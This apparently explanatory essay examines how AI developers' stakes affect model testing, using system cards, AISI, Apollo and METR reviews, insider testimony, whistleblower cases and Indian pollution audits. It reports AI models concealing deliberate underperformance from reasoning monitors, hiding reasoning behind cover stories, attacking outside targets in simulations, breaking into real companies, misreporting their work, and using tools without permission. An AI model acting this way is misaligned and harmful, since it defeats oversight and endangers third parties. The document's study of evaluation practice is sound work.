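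The grader flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 and Sol 73 times. At levels 1 and 2, it flagged 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. Astra therefore misbehaved in fewer than one task in a thousand if only level 3 counts, or in about one in seven if the lower levels count too. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable than either of these rates, because the same grader judged both models.

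Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Astra expressed this suspicion in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model expressed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it can't remove tasks in which a model suspected a test and didn't write it down.

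OpenAI interpreted an unclear biology result cautiously. Astra scored 63% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the experts' 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%, and kept the stricter safeguards that go with a "High" rating for biological and chemical risk.

Astra did better than Sol on the alignment tests but was also much better at hiding what it was doing, and the release decision depended on weighing these two findings. When OpenAI told the models to fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose and to conceal this, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. AISI similarly found that Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

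OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol and that the evidence of hiding came largely from tests where OpenAI had told the model to hide. But alignment tests are less reassuring if the model can conceal its reasons for behaving well. The outside testers had no part in the decision to release, though someone with no stake in the launch might have made the same one.

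### Where the government's testers disagreed

In AISI's hacking test, Astra was given a very difficult task and had internet access that seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other AI models simulated everything Astra encountered, so it could do no real damage. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to win the trust of the people who ran them. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

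OpenAI's summary of this test gave no figures for older models, so readers of the system card could have assumed that Astra behaved better than its predecessors and that the attacks were a remaining flaw. On 28 September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attempted such attacks more often than Sol. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives a much higher rate than the card's 12%, possibly because the later figure covers different runs or counts more kinds of action.

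OpenAI and AISI could both be right. OpenAI's tests mostly gave the model a blocked command, a warning or a planted target, while AISI's test offered an apparent way out onto the internet. A model can learn to stay within one kind of limit and still break another. Astra may also have attempted more of these attacks because it was better at carrying them out.

Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its environment is simulated. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models attacked a real environment after wrongly describing parts of it as simulated.

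Outside testers with limited time found a problem getting worse in an area where OpenAI reported improvement. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's tests were too narrow, although it doesn't show that OpenAI chose them to get a good result. OpenAI had let AISI test the model before release and described the attacks in its own system card.

Apollo's results were more favourable than most of OpenAI's own, but Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. It had only three days with the model, and at the highest reasoning setting the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples.

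AISI's later work supports OpenAI's most alarming judgement, its rating of Astra as "Critical" for hacking ability. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) tested the models with their safeguards off on an imitation company network. Security reviewers had checked the network's design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in, but both models found one. OpenAI was therefore not playing down this danger, though customers can also take a "Critical" rating as a sign that a model is very capable.

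### When the test changes

OpenAI revised some of Astra's published scores within three weeks of its release. On 22 September, it corrected the results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. It updated some of the alignment tests the same day and added Astra's results on the new versions. It recorded these changes in a public log.

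Scoring rules can also change which model scores higher. HealthBench tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI adjusts for length. On the basic version, the older GPT-5.5 led Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment, and Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5 after it. The adjustment is reasonable, and OpenAI publishes both sets of scores. Astra also beat GPT-5.5 with or without the adjustment on the version designed for clinicians, which OpenAI considers more informative. But if a company published only its adjusted scores, outsiders couldn't tell that a new rule had moved a model from slightly behind to slightly ahead.

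Companies also retire tests. OpenAI dropped two tests of hidden hostile instructions because recent models had become too good at them, and it is replacing two of its three tests for the most serious level of biological risk. It reported the old biology tests one last time alongside the new ones. There are good reasons to retire tests, since one that every model passes has little value, but each replacement makes it harder to compare a model with earlier ones. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

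The danger is the same as when a builder looks for faults only in the tests her system fails. To check for it, outsiders would need to know which tests a company had considered replacing and what the results were at the time. None of the changes to Astra's tests shows that OpenAI was trying to make the model look better.

Models can also change after outsiders have tested them. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access for a new assessment.

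### Two rivals test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in early summer 2025 and published the results in August. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned. Of OpenAI's models, o3 behaved most robustly. The other three cooperated more readily with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

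Anthropic's verdict on o3 was favourable, even though a competitor has an obvious reason to find faults. Each company knew that the other was about to publish a verdict on its models, which may have discouraged harsh judgements. The models were already public, so a bad result could embarrass a company but couldn't delay a launch. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's own testers already knew about the problems Anthropic found, so the exercise isn't evidence of how much they had missed.

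Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the science of such tests was "new and far from mature". Two competent teams could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model even if neither had a stake in it.

### Outsiders who review the company's argument

An outsider can also check a company's reasoning without repeating all its tests. In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in particular ways. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the first of these reports in October 2025. It saw an unpublished version and judged that Anthropic's reasons for leaving some material out of the public one were justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions, so METR may have found problems that Anthropic fixed before publication.

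In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's alignment tests could detect bad behaviour, since the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspected there was more.

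METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence when it released the model.

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

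Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer with a weak argument. A stake in the result could explain this, because people often check convenient evidence less carefully. But the miscounted answer is only one error, and careless mistakes sometimes favour the person who makes them by chance. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was true would have missed both the miscount and the weakness of the argument.

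METR and Anthropic agreed more straightforwardly about a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic judged the risk from automated AI research to be low and reported that METR's testing was consistent with that judgment.

None of these comparisons assigned evaluators to models at random. Companies that invite reviewers may be more careful than those that don't, or more confident about what the reviewers will find. A company that invites reviewers for one report also may not do so for the next. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

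Companies may also control what outsiders publish. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside testers sign confidentiality agreements and that it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all of them, although some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. This removes one financial incentive to report favorable results, but a tester who found a serious problem in a model that OpenAI never released would still need the company's permission to publish.

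METR has since obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies had no right to approve publication, unlike some companies in earlier arrangements. However, METR says it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability.

### What developers and outsiders each report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. The comparison covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

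Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven topics. A report got 0 for leaving the topic out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for results with enough detail to understand them properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while outside reports averaged 2.64 and scored higher on every topic.

This gap exaggerates the difference in effort. Outside studies entered the sample because they evaluated one of these topics, so they could hardly score 0, whereas a developer's report could score 0 on every topic it left out. The outside papers had also passed peer review. The scores measure how fully someone described an evaluation, not its quality, so a poor test described carefully could get full marks.

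Both developers and outsiders covered sensitive content relatively well, but only 8% of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Outsiders covered those conditions even less, because they can't find out how many people a company hired or what it paid them. Outsiders can test a model for bias by using it, but they need the developer's help to study how the company built the model.

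Developers' coverage of some topics has declined. Their average score for environmental costs was at least 2 in mid-2022 and below 0.3 in the first three quarters of 2025. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest. The decline was not steady, though, and reporting on bias recovered in the third quarter of 2025.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit developer, said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Both statements directly describe selective reporting, but ten people are too few to show how common it is.

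A commercial stake doesn't explain everything. Non-profit developers scored 0.56 on average for the reports they released with their models, the same as companies, and government developers scored only 0.36. One interviewee thought non-profits had too little money to evaluate widely. But non-profits reported more than companies about environmental impacts, as one would expect if companies were avoiding an embarrassing subject.

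The study also doesn't cover catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues left out joint work with groups such as AISI and METR because it concerned dangers like biological weapons. Companies that neglect social impacts in their reports could still test thoroughly for those dangers.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

Outside evaluations can improve safety only if someone acts on them. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence that this happens in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were unfavourable findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

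They judged that 179 findings met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

A company could easily fix a problem without meeting this definition. For example, an outside team might tell a company that a certain kind of question gets around its model's safeguards. The company might then retrain the model before release and list "improved robustness" in the system card. Casper and colleagues would have no way to connect that entry to the outside team's finding. The company might also say little because the details would help attackers, or because its own testers had already found the problem.

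If companies had quietly acted on half of the 154 findings, they would have addressed about 57% of the 179 significant risks instead of 14%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, which is itself a problem because customers and regulators can't check a repair they don't know about. Even a public response doesn't prove that a repair worked.

The study also can't show that companies ignore outsiders because they have a stake in the models. It would need to compare outside findings with equally serious ones from the companies' own testers, but those internal findings are mostly secret. Governments don't sell the models, yet Casper and colleagues could document a policy response to only 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

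Companies can document their responses to outside reviews when they want to. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside experts to review its method for estimating how dangerous a modified version could become. It changed the method in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

### Bad news from the companies themselves

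Some of the most damaging findings about AI models have come from their developers. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet, and nobody noticed the break-ins at the time.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) credit both companies for disclosing these incidents but object that nothing required them to. They argue that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered the incidents. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification, so he has a stake in this argument too. Hugging Face's security team had independently noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep its incident quiet for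 long. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of honesty, but it also shows that the company's staff had missed three break-ins until another company's announcement prompted them to look.

OpenAI stopped a release in September 2026 because of its own testers' results. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI had been aiming to launch it in October.

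*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

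This is strong evidence that internal safety tests are not only for show. OpenAI's employees judged their employer's newest product unfavourably, and the company accepted their verdict. The problems were also in areas where OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so its testers could evidently tell a better model from a worse one.

One halted release can't show how strict a company's testers are. A company that accepts more risk than the public does would still stop its most dangerous models. The halted model, GPT-6.1 Astra, could have exceeded both the company's risk limit and the public's, while earlier releases could have exceeded only the public's.

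The circumstances also made this release easier to abandon than most. OpenAI already had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of the month and two related models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). After a summer of incidents involving misbehaving models, another could have seriously harmed the company. A test result as bad as GPT-6.1 Astra's might have had less influence if a competitor had been ahead and OpenAI had no other model ready to launch.

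The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's decision to shelve the model as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Such cases could be rare because most models are safe enough, because developers usually fix problems before launch, or because they usually launch despite them. To find out which, outsiders would need the internal test results for released models as well as for the shelved one.

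## What staff inside AI companies say about testing their employer's models

Only the companies' own staff have seen those internal test results, and in 2026 many of them said publicly or told reporters that they were worried. A stake in the outcome could affect what an employee privately believes, what she says at work, or what reaches the public. For example, a tester might think a model is too dangerous to release, tell her manager only that it needs more work, and later read in the system card that it met the company's standards.

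### Staff who are not optimists

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

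OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that its staff had these fears.

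It is unclear how many people "many employees" refers to. If the two companies employed 8,000 people and only 5% of them thought this way, that would be 400 people, more than enough to supply two dozen sources. The sources also chose to talk, and some may have been describing their colleagues' views as well as their own.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that three Anthropic researchers had already expressed similar fears under their own names in September. Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable AI, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

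Marks's impression that senior staff are more worried is difficult to reconcile with the simple claim that insiders are optimists. Senior staff usually have more shares and more responsibility for the product, so they should worry least if a stake makes people complacent. But his impression is not a survey result, and senior staff may also know more about unreleased models. They might be even more worried if they had no shares.

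Someone can also fear AI in general and still be too lenient about the model she tested last week. Her stake may affect her reasons for continuing more than her estimate of the danger. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). If a rival would soon release something equally dangerous, stopping would seem to achieve little, even to someone who thinks the risk is 10%. This argument may be correct, but it is convenient for anyone who wants to continue. Coxon thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

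Coxon is a poor fit for the theory that the warnings are self-interested. Critics suspect this because frightening claims make a product sound powerful and could bring regulation that favours the leading companies. But Coxon told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He still had a stake in the industry through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which someone trying to damage the company would probably not have said. He did fear that a company under pressure to race would "skip steps in the oversight process".

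Insiders and outsiders may also disagree for reasons unrelated to money. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive progress. The company researchers may have been better informed, or they may have joined their companies because they already expected rapid progress.

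### What staff say at work

Employees' findings sometimes change decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The next month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own testers' results.

Staff responded less cautiously to an early warning of the Hugging Face hack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the employees on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In hindsight they were too lenient, but people who deal with many alerts can make this mistake even when they have no stake in a release.

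*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a poll of people who work on AI, in which 82% said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity. If these percentages refer only to the people who had stayed quiet, about a third of everyone surveyed had done so at least partly because they feared losing equity.

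The poll is weak evidence about safety testing. It came from a marketing agency, which benefits from a striking headline, and "AI workers" could include many people who never test a leading company's models. Someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would also count towards the 82%.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out, however, that employees may censor themselves with outside reviewers if they would all gain from a release or a rise in the company's value. A tester who delays a launch may then cost her colleagues money as well as herself. This pressure has probably grown, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and Anthropic has since done so.

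OpenAI's safety framework lets employees request a summary of test results and report suspected violations, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the framework guaranteed them neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident independently. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

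OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

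The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she lost hers because she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni said he believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

The three gave more detail in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They say Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and told the executive within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, and he says he removed sensitive details from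 documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. All three deny leaking information for a press article about a technique behind Astra that would make it harder to monitor.

Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation, so a researcher could have broken a rule by doing something that had been normal a month earlier. A company whose models can hack other companies also has good reason to be strict about information. To judge whether OpenAI applied its rules fairly, outsiders would need to see the rules and the messages, and know how it treats employees who share flattering information without permission.

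Even if the dismissals were justified, a tester who doesn't know what her former colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. That would undermine embedded assessment, which OpenAI had promised only weeks earlier and which the letter urges it to carry out. The three researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but the three have an interest in how people see their dismissal, and nobody has measured the effect.

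The researchers also write in their letter that, until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They count the company's work with outside auditors that summer among their proudest achievements. This is some evidence that OpenAI had not always silenced its safety staff, though it also supports the researchers' argument that the company has changed for the worse.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Karl Koch, who helps AI employees speak out, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

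### From silence clauses to whistleblower law

An earlier dispute at OpenAI was about what former employees could say. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

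In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with company boards, regulators and an independent organisation. Computer Weekly reports that they accepted employees should try such a process first once it existed, but wanted the freedom to go public until then. Ordinary whistleblower laws protected them little, because they cover people who report illegal acts, and most of the risks the employees feared weren't illegal.

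California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks at companies developing the most advanced models. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law itself, to certain managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so it would probably not protect someone dismissed for telling METR too much.

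No equivalent federal law covers employees of AI companies. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen proposed protections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the main bills on advanced AI were still proposals in early December.

In answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said its whistleblowing policy was public, while Anthropic said it had one but had not published it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, over a campaign for better internal channels.

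Even a good law against retaliation can be hard to use. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

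### Belief, speech and publication

A stake seems to have the most effect on what people say in public. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but express fear in private. Similarly, in the experiment with jars of coins, a financial incentive changed advisers' public suggestions much more than their private estimates. Kokotajlo's case is more direct evidence because, whatever he believed about OpenAI's models, he could have lost his shares for refusing to give up his right to criticise the company.

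The pressure appears to depend on what employees want to say. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI could advance beyond people's ability to control it. The 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 393 of his colleagues. They asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development and didn't criticise any particular company or model. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the statement's aims, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Signing it was therefore much less risky than saying that an employer's latest model had failed a test.

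People with more specific complaints often stay anonymous. AIWI has documented 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of AI employees raising concerns, and found that in most cases they went outside the company only after raising the concern internally had failed. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to contact a journalist, so these cases don't show that internal complaints usually fail.

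How a stake in the company affects staff's private beliefs is the hardest effect to observe. Staff who have persuaded themselves that a model is safe have no safety concerns to leak or resign over, so they rarely appear in testimony of this kind. The employees who do voice worries show that a stake doesn't make everyone complacent, but their testimony can't establish how many colleagues it has made too optimistic.

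AIWI is trying to reach more of those colleagues with an anonymous survey of staff at six leading AI companies. The survey, developed with Coventry University, covers barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. People still choose whether to take part and don't have to name their employer, so it would be difficult to compare their answers with what each company has published about its models.

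## What happened where building and judging were separated

Testimony from people inside AI companies can't show what they would report if they no longer answered to the builder. Other industries have changed who their assessors answer to, and researchers made that change at randomly chosen factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid a private firm to measure its pollution and report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different system with the regulator's help. The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them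 textile factories.

The old system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a stricter version of the rotation that Moore and colleagues wanted for accountants. But plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

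At 233 of the plants, the researchers changed four things about the audits. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced, typically about ten days later, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

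Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants that were still under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The rechecks found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors had therefore falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

Auditors under the old system placed 73% of their readings for particles in chimney smoke just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The rechecks found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. They also found more plants far below the limit than the auditors had. An auditor who invents a reading has little reason to make it very low, since one just under the limit satisfies the client and doesn't attract attention.

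The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but didn't end them. Auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

More honest firms might have volunteered for the new system, so Duflo and colleagues also compared each firm's reports under the two systems. Nine firms worked under both in the first year, and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at a plant that had hired it. Differences in honesty or skill between firms can't explain this, although a firm could have sent different staff to the two kinds of plant. The evidence is weaker when the comparison uses rechecks to adjust for each plant's true pollution (p = 0.12), because far fewer readings were rechecked.

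Unlike the participants in the laboratory experiments, these auditors had real clients to lose. But the study is better evidence of what people report than of what they believe. The concentration of a chemical in waste water leaves much less room for interpretation than the value of a football team, and an auditor who never took a sample can't have misjudged the concentration. The old system seems to have produced mostly invented figures, with little sign of the self-deception that motivated reasoning involves.

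### Four changes at once

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately. They also argue that some would have failed alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with a central pool or occasional rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing figures. And an auditor assigned by the regulator but paid too little still couldn't afford to take the samples.

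Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. When it began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend at plants in the new system, but not at the other plants. However, the bonus was not assigned at random, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have contributed.

Plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were releasing 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten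 times the limit. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

In a second experiment, the regulator more than doubled its own inspections at randomly chosen plants, from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) gave preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a report to one of their funders. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The estimated fall was about half as large as the one from better audits.

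The same report puts the extra cost of a proper audit at about $400 per plant per year and the cost of rechecks at $180. The journal article estimates total costs of about $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300 from cleaner air and water. The benefit estimate is very uncertain because the researchers had no good figures for India and used pollution charges from China and Colombia instead. They conclude in their report to the funder that they can't rule out the possibility of no net gain.

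The researchers also had a stake in the reform, since they designed and then evaluated it, and one of the lead investigators worked for the regulator. Most of the staff who measured pollution at the end came from the agencies that had done the rechecks, so some may have known which plants were in the new system. Random assignment and standard laboratory tests still left some room for bias, though much less than a judgement about a borderline knee would.

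Gujarat acted on the results slowly and only in part. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a funder of the study, the regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court's permission. The regulator then introduced random assignment and fixed fees. By 2019, it still had no on-site rechecks. Its officials were reading through the audit reports instead, which can reveal a missing page but not whether an auditor took a sample. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits whom.

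In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for auditors to be assigned at random. The rules bar auditors from checking their own earlier work or any project in which they have a financial interest. But they leave fees to later guidelines and mention audits that a project's owner assigns. If owners can choose the auditor for some audits, part of the old problem could return.

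### How a data monitoring committee works

Drug companies can use a data monitoring committee to separate the people who run a trial from those who watch its results. American guidance on these committees dates from 2006. The US Food and Drug Administration published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The draft isn't yet in effect, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, an undated article from Advarra, a company that sells services to clinical trials. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, but the draft strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious harm.

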